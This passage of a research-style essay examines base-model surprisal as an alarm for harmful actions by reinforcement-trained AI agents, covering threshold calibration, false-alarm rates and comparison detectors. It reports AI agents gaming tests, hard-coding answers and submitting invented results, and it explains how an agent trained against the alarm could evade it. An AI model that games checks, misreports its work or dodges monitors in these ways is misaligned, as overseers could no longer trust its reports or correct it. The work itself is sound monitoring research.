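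Nobody has built such an imitator for language, and the exact version is impossible to compute. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several separately trained models, but they hesitate to endorse this where the outcome could be catastrophic, because all the models might share a mistake. A reviewer could similarly score a plan with several reference models and use the lowest probability, but this would cause more false alarms whenever one model lacks some ordinary knowledge.

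### Harmful acts with human precedents

Harmful plans can also score as likely because people cheat on tests, falsify reports, lie to customers and break into computers, and write about it. Court records, security manuals, novels and forum posts describing these acts can all end up in pretraining data. A base model that has learned these texts well should give such acts a realistic probability, or a higher one, because writers favour dramatic events over uneventful ones. Better imitation would not remove this cause.

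Context can raise that probability further. In a log where someone has already copied a password file, the natural next command is an attempt to crack it.

A limit on likelihood is meant to prevent only acts that people rarely commit. The forum post *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that people who specify a reward may forget some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. On this view, the reward has to penalize common misconduct. The approach fails if developers reward passing tests and forget that programmers sometimes cheat on them.

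### Reward hacking before reinforcement learning

Models cheat on tests before any reinforcement learning on those tests. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tracked this cheating through 325 training runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but did not show the function. The model could write its own version, and it earned full reward if its solution passed either the real tests or the ones it had written.

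Hacking was rare at first, then spread. Deng and colleagues define its onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled solutions are hacks. The starting rate alone did not determine the onset, and a model that hacked more before training sometimes reached it later. Generating more solutions per problem could make the onset earlier, because a hack with a 1 percent probability appears at least once among 16 solutions 15 percent of the time and among 64 solutions 47 percent of the time.

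In a second set of runs, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a solution that passed only those tests still earned full reward. Before training, such solutions were relatively often honest but faulty attempts, and much more rarely blatant hard-coding of the expected answers. Hard-coding still came to dominate, so a reviewer who ranked faults by their probability under the starting model would have wrongly put honest mistakes first.

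Some of the early hacks may have been innocent. Deng and colleagues classified a solution as a hack if the model's own tests were strictly weaker than the real suite, which typically has dozens of cases. Many programmers write a few quick tests next to their code, so a base model should score that habit as likely, even though training later turned it into cheating.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar rise on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B initially hacked at a rate of 4 percent, which corresponds to a surprisal of 4.6 bits. The rate rose to 41 percent after training on example solutions and then RLVR on a different task. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3 percent after the training on example solutions and 17 percent after RLVR.

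### From DeepSeek-V3 to R1-Zero

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks in a sandbox, such as searching server logs or training a small model, and recorded when they took a shortcut that the task did not permit. The prompts did not mention monitoring, and honest solutions were available. The most striking comparison is between two DeepSeek models, where the rate of shortcuts rose from 0.6 percent in one to 13.9 percent in the other.

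DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining. According to Thaman, V3 was then trained mainly on example responses, while R1-Zero was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The 95 percent confidence intervals were 0.1 to 2.6 percent for V3 and 10.0 to 18.5 percent for R1-Zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

An event with a probability of 0.6 percent has a surprisal of 7.4 bits, slightly more than that of one character in a random password. Across V3's confidence interval, the surprisal ranges from about 5.3 to 10 bits. At R1-Zero's rate, it is 2.8 bits. An agent could therefore become 23 times as likely to cheat while the log-probability of that decision changes by only 4.5 bits. Ordinary variation in the wording of a plan could easily hide a change that small.

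The 0.6 percent rate was measured after V3's post-training, which may have made cheating rarer or more common than in the base model. The two models also differ in ways other than reinforcement learning, so Thaman calls the comparison observational. The precise figures need caution too. Thaman describes 40 six-step tasks and 35 longer chains per model, so V3's rate would amount to one or two incidents. One incident would be more than 1 percent of the results for any of the four task types, yet the paper gives V3 rates as low as 0.4 percent for a single type.

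The reasoning behind the shortcuts sounded ordinary. In one case, R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. Its reasoning described this as prioritising a valid submission because time was short. Among models with visible reasoning, 72 percent of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, often one of efficiency or pragmatism. Employees justify cutting corners in similar words, so a base model would probably score both the act and the explanation as likely.

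Cheating also became more likely when the tasks were harder to do honestly. On versions with more data and tighter limits, V3's rate rose to 3.9 percent, a surprisal of 4.7 bits, and two Claude models that had not cheated on the standard versions cheated in 1 to 2 percent of cases. A threshold that catches cheating on easy tasks could therefore miss it on difficult ones.

### Whether training keeps agents close to their base

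Some researchers expect current training methods to prevent bizarre strategies. The LessWrong post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* gives the example of a device that is told to get someone's mother out of a burning building and does so by blowing the building up. The post suggests that such failures were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but are uncommon in language models. One possible explanation is that modern algorithms make actions that have already worked more likely and limit how much each update changes the distribution over actions. A model trained this way would seldom blow up the building unless similar strategies had worked before.

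*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) provides evidence for part of this view. The researchers found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs is implicitly biased towards the solutions with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, whereas training on example solutions can produce a model arbitrarily far from it.

One objection, in a reply to the LessWrong post, is that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, so the model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking. The SimHack runs support this objection, since hacking came to dominate despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 or 0.01. Raising a hack's probability from 0.6 percent to near certainty adds about 5.1 nats of KL divergence. By the usual formula, that gives a penalty of about 0.05 at the larger coefficient, while passing the tests in those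 runs earned a reward of 3.

Developers also apply the penalty more loosely than they used to. An early method raised the coefficient whenever the divergence exceeded a target, which worked roughly like a budget. Lambert notes that the current version of TRL, a library for this kind of training, no longer includes this method, and that another codebase uses a constant of 0.05. Cohen and colleagues tried a constant penalty before settling on a budget. The penalty became too small to matter once an agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty large enough to prevent that also stopped the agent from learning. Training in stages loosens the limit further if each stage measures divergence only from the one before. If each of three stages allows a factor of 100, together they allow a factor of a million.

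Even if training keeps agents as close to their base model as possible, the closest solution may not be honest. Suppose a base model solves a difficult task honestly in 0.1 percent of attempts and passes the check by cheating in 0.6 percent, and both earn full reward. Of all the policies that always earn full reward, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model keeps these two outcomes in their original proportions. It cheats 86 percent of the time, yet its divergence from the base model is only 7.2 bits.

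## Setting and testing an alarm threshold

To turn a typicality score into an alarm, the reviewer has to choose a threshold above which a person checks the action. Any workable threshold will miss harmful actions with ordinary scores. The aim is to catch as many other harmful actions as possible without raising more alarms than people can check.

### Calibrating by type of action

The procedure has five steps:

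1. Collect trajectories of people and agents doing ordinary work, and remove any that contain harmful actions.
2. Score each action with the reference model, correct the score for context, and sort the actions by type, such as reading a file, changing a setting or deleting data.
3. Set a threshold for each type from the scores of its ordinary actions.
4. Test the thresholds on known anomalies that played no part in setting them.
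5. Have people review a sample of new actions from both sides of the thresholds.

The first step needs work from both people and agents. Agents format commands in their own ways, so a threshold based only on human work would flag harmless habits. If it were based only on agent work, a strategy common among agents would count as ordinary even if few people would choose it. One compromise is to set the threshold from agent trajectories that people have checked, then count how many human actions exceed it.

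Separate thresholds for each type of action matter because scores vary more for some types than for others. Suppose 1 percent of ordinary file reads score above 2.5 standard deviations and 1 percent of ordinary configuration changes score above 4. A single threshold of 3 would flag too many configuration changes and miss some odd file reads.

The reviewer can set the threshold at the *k*th highest score among *n* ordinary actions. A new ordinary action from the same source will exceed it with an average probability of *k*/(*n* + 1). With 999 ordinary deletions, the tenth highest score gives an average false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and the highest gives 0.1 percent. A rate of 0.01 percent requires at least 9,999 deletions. Confirming with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.01 percent requires about 30,000 more deletions with no false alarms. A reviewer won't have that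 many examples of a rare action such as deleting a backup, so a person should approve each backup deletion or similarly rare action.

These figures assume that actions are independent, but actions in the same trajectory tend to score alike. The reviewer should therefore use each trajectory for either calibration or testing, not both. Scores can also change as a task goes on. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) reports every measurement relative to a clean run of the same task at the same step, because entropy drifts as a conversation lengthens.

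Known anomalies for the fourth step could come from *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of 3,632 trajectories in which agents exploited flaws in 331 environments. The test also needs enough anomalies to estimate the detection rate precisely. If an alarm catches 45 of 50, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 78 to 97 percent.

In the last step, reviewers should not know which actions the alarm flagged, and they need more than the transcript. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model that saw only the task, the trajectory and the outcome missed 65 percent of reward hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5 percent of legitimate runs. To judge such cases, reviewers also need the code that grades the task and a record of what earned the reward. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for this evidence. *CURA* (2026) found 64 false claims of success by agents operating a desktop computer,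 and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle.

Hacks are easier to detect when agents write down their intentions. GPT-5.4 detected 82 percent of the hacks in *Terminal Wrench* at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent when given the full reasoning, but only 44 percent when given just the actions and observations. A likelihood alarm would be most valuable when the agent's reasoning is missing or misleading.

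### Few harmful actions among many

Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and an alarm catches 90 percent of the harmful ones. The table shows the results at three false-alarm rates, meaning the share of harmless actions that the alarm flags. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Precision |
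|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The general formula is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f(1-b)}$$

Here *r* is the recall, the share of harmful actions that the alarm catches, *b* is the base rate of harmful actions, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be correct, *f* must be about *r* times *b*, which is 0.009 percent in this example. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, the reviewers need 336 hours at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and just over 6 hours at 0.01 percent.

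The table is too favourable to the stricter thresholds, because raising a threshold usually lets more harmful actions through. If recall fell to 30 percent at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, precision would be 23 percent and the alarm would miss 70 of the 100 harmful actions.

Even 90 percent recall at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent is optimistic. The monitor in *CURA* caught 41 percent of failed tasks with a false-alarm limit of 10 percent, and 56 percent with a limit of 20 percent. That monitor could still be useful because failed tasks are much more common than the harmful actions in this example.

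The base rate also depends on the agent. At the shortcut rates Thaman measured, an alarm with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would have a precision of 35 percent on DeepSeek-V3 and 94 percent on R1-Zero. A developer who tested the alarm on R1-Zero would greatly overestimate its precision on V3.

For a new agent, the reviewer has to estimate the base rate of harmful actions from a sample. Even a sample of 3,000 actions with no harmful ones is consistent with a rate of up to 0.1 percent. Deng and colleagues faced the same problem when they used a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning to predict when it would start hacking. Their simulator replaces an observed rate of zero with a small positive probability.

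Random samples are also a weak check on what the alarm misses. In the example with a million actions, about 990,000 go unflagged at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and 10 of those are harmful. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the unflagged actions at random would have about a 1 percent chance of finding even one harmful action. It is better to read more of the actions just below the threshold and more of the irreversible ones, and to estimate recall from known anomalies.

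### Harmless causes of high surprisal

Ordinary agent work contains many improbable tokens. The reviewer can often recognize a harmless cause by comparing surprisal with entropy at each token.

| Cause | Pattern in the token scores | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Surprisal and entropy both high throughout | Recompute the hash |
| Rare name | High surprisal at the first mention, low afterwards | Find the name in the task or records |
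| Unfamiliar tool | Surprisal well above entropy in the command and its options | Score again with the tool's manual in the context |
| New correct solution | Surprisal well above entropy at one decision, ordinary afterwards | Test the result |

A file hash is a string computed from a file's contents to identify it. A common kind has 64 characters, each with 16 possible values, so it adds about 256 bits of surprisal. As with a random password, subtracting the entropy removes nearly all of this. If the hash already appears in the context, the model can predict the copy, so surprisal and entropy are both low. A wrong character in the copy would then combine high surprisal with low entropy, and would be worth checking.

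Subtracting the entropy corrects less well for rare names. Just before a surname, the entropy might be 9 bits, because the model spreads most of its probability over a few hundred common names. A rare surname might have a surprisal of 20 bits the first time it appears, but only 1 bit when the agent repeats it.

An unfamiliar tool can produce a larger gap, because the model may assign high probability to an older tool that does the same job. If the score falls sharply when the tool's manual is added to the context, unfamiliarity was probably the cause. This test works only if the manual doesn't recommend the action under review, since a recommendation would lower the score by itself.

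A new correct solution is the hardest case, because its token scores can look exactly like those of a harmful decision, such as turning off the disk monitor to silence an alarm. To tell them apart, somebody has to analyse what the action achieves, as with AlphaGo's move 37.

Some systems filter out uninformative tokens before averaging surprisal. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) discards numbers, common function words and any token whose probability exceeds a set level. Suppose a step has one token with a surprisal of 9 nats and 99 with 0.05 nats each. The ordinary average is 0.14 nats, but if the filter removes the 99 predictable tokens, the average is 9 nats. The filter doesn't remove all the harmless causes of high surprisal. It drops purely numeric tokens, but pieces of a hash that contain letters can remain.

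Tayebati and colleagues also measure repetition, since an agent stuck in a loop can have low surprisal. They compare each of the agent's turns with its recent ones and multiply the similarity in meaning by the overlap in words. A loop scores high on both, while an agent working through a list of customers uses different names each time, which reduces the overlap in words. A step's score is the largest of several weighted warning signs, including surprisal and repetition, and a trajectory's score depends mostly on its worst steps. The method uses the agent's own probabilities to predict failed tasks, so it doesn't measure how unusual a strategy would be for people.

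### Alarms on vehicle logs and agent plans

Bogdan, Cazacu and Vasilie (2025), in *Good Enough to Learn*, tested something close to a pure likelihood alarm on vehicle logs. They trained a language model from scratch on messages sent by one of a car's control units, then tried two alarms for detecting delayed or missing messages. The top-k alarm flags a token that is not among the model's *k* most likely candidates, and the perplexity alarm flags a token whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

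The researchers chose the perplexity alarm over the top-k alarm because it reacted more clearly when they moved a message to the wrong place in the log, and it had higher recall in the main test. They added a filter that required three consecutive lines above the threshold. The final system found 60 percent of the anomalous lines with a precision of 90 percent. When they counted groups of consecutive anomalies instead of lines, recall and precision were both 81 percent.

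These results are encouraging, but vehicle messages are far more regular than an agent's work. With its best settings, the model predicted more than 98 percent of tokens correctly. The filter suits delays that affect many lines, but an agent can do serious harm with a single command. The final score was also not a pure likelihood, because Bogdan and colleagues had fine-tuned the model to be less certain about known anomalies. The labels came from an unreliable rule-based system, so some apparent false alarms may have been real anomalies.

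Two detectors built for agents do not use base-model likelihood. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first converted each step of a plan into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averaged the steps. Standard outlier detectors applied to these averages had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of at most 0.69. Averaging diluted the strange steps, as it does with surprisal.

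Training a model to match each trajectory to its task raised the F1 score to about 0.82. Advani's final detector combined this matching with a network that reads the steps in order and reconstructs them, producing a large error when a plan is badly ordered. It had an F1 score of 0.92 on test plans into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps. In one example, an agent handling a customer's phone contract also searched for new applications to download. The F1 score fell with plan length, from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten.

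Advani chose the threshold that maximized the F1 score on a validation set. The same GPT-5 procedure produced the anomalies in that set and those used to obtain the score of 0.92, so that score is weak evidence of how well the detector catches unfamiliar kinds of anomaly. The detector caught 86 percent and 92 percent of the failures in two outside collections with different failures, but neither collection contained normal trajectories, so an alarm that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent.

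In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on labelled examples. They took successful trajectories from 13 tasks, altered one step in each, and had a language model continue from there. The anomalies included faulty reasoning, wasted steps and continuing when the task was already finished or impossible. People who checked 500 examples agreed with about 95 percent of the labels.

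The detector, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, reads a trajectory, classifies it as normal or anomalous, and locates the first error. Its F1 score, averaged over normal and anomalous trajectories, was 81.8 percent, compared with 70.4 percent for the same model without this training. It correctly identified the faulty step 53.8 percent of the time, while no untrained model exceeded 10 percent. On simulated physical tasks that Liu and colleagues had left out of training, it detected anomalies almost as well but located errors less often.

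Both detectors would produce many false alarms in normal use. TrajectoryGuard's precision and recall on its synthetic test imply that it flagged about 5 percent of valid plans. If 1 plan in 100 were anomalous, about 15 percent of its alarms would be correct. Half of TrajAD's test set was anomalous. If its reported precision of 82.9 percent refers to those anomalies, only about 5 percent of its alarms would be correct at the same 1-in-100 rate.

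The anomalies in both studies were mostly mistakes. The reviewer fears that reinforcement learning will produce strange strategies that complete the task, and these may contain no mistakes for such a detector to find.

### The missing test on reinforcement-trained agents

No paper appears to have tested base-model likelihood as an alarm for harmful actions by agents trained with reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues scored trained agents' actions under the agents' starting model, but they did not label harmful actions or set a threshold.

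In the closest test, which concerns chatbots, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) examined whether perplexity helps to catch kinds of misbehaviour that a safety classifier has never seen (*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*). They fine-tuned a pretrained model on safe conversations and added its perplexity on each new conversation, multiplied by a weight, to the classifier's score. They set the threshold so that the alarm flagged 1 percent of familiar safe conversations. They used no examples of the seven unfamiliar failures in training or in setting the threshold.

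The table gives the recall for each kind of failure, using Gemma 2 9B.

| Failure | Classifier alone | Classifier and perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% |
| Deception about missing tools or failed calls | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% |
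| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8 to 43.1 percent, but those averages include a familiar kind of unsafe conversation. For the seven unfamiliar failures alone, average recall rose from 31.3 to 36.3 percent.

The combined alarm failed on the hidden tool calls, the cases most like an agent's work. In these conversations, the assistant secretly took actions such as sending a user's data to a third party, and the alarm caught about one in a thousand. Feng and colleagues explain that only a few tokens in such conversations are unusual, so averaging hides them. Scoring each action separately might do better, but they did not test this. Their score also included the user's messages, so part of the improvement on jailbreaks may have come from unusual prompts.

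Adding perplexity to the classifier also increased false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless text. The combined alarm flagged 10.9 percent of safe conversations translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. Another detector, based on the model's internal activations, flagged 98.4 percent when combined with the classifier. Adding 20 Swahili examples to that detector's training data reduced this to 7.6 percent without lowering recall. Once reviewers identify the harmless cause of a false alarm, developers may therefore be able to correct some such alarms with a few added training examples, though the paper does not report the same correction for perplexity.

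*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) made a related comparison in earlier work on reinforcement learning. It measured how far an unknown policy's actions were from those of a trusted policy, and used the distance to detect reward hacking. Every detector had an AUROC below 0.60 on at least one task, so a trusted reference doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, even when a detector can compare actions directly rather than wording.

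A direct test could follow the design of *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), which compared models trained with and without a loophole to exploit. Its score measures how much reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. The score rose sharply when one model began to exploit the loophole, and stayed flat or fell in the other. To test likelihood this way, researchers could train two agents from one base model, one with a loophole and one without, score both agents' actions under the base model, and report how many exploits exceed the threshold at false-alarm rates of 0.1 and 0.01 percent. The agent without the loophole would show how far ordinary training raises the scores.

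### When the score becomes a training target

A developer with a working alarm may be tempted to train agents not to trigger it. The agent can lower its score by choosing more ordinary actions, as intended. But it can also keep a harmful strategy and describe it in more common words, split it into less surprising steps, or add predictable text that lowers the average.

Suppose an alarm initially catches 90 of 100 harmful actions. Training the agent against the alarm reduces the number of harmful actions to 40, of which the alarm catches 4. Harmful actions have fallen by 60 percent, but correct alarms have fallen by 96 percent, and the number of harmful actions the alarm misses has risen from 10 to 36. A developer who judged progress by the drop in alarms would greatly overestimate it.

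The usual KL penalty already applies some of this pressure when the same model serves as the reference in training and later scores the agent. The divergence is the average surprisal of the agent's outputs under the reference model minus the agent's own entropy, so the penalty rewards outputs with lower surprisal under that model. Zhu and colleagues trained with such a penalty, using the same model as the reference and for scoring. Their training therefore encouraged trained and untrained actions to have similar scores to some extent, although the penalty was so small that it probably had little effect.

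A developer can create the same problem without putting the score in the reward. Discarding flagged trajectories before the next round of training, or releasing whichever version of the agent triggers the fewest alarms, favours behaviour that the alarm misses. Letting an agent try again after each blocked action has a similar effect. If the alarm has an independent 90 percent chance of catching each attempt at a harmful action, an agent that makes ten attempts has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one past it.

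Keeping a second reference model out of training helps only partly. Base models trained on similar web text give similar scores, so training the agent against one will probably lower the scores from the other too. The developer should also collect a new set of known anomalies from the agent after training and measure recall again, because anomalies from before training cannot show whether the agent has learned to avoid the alarm.
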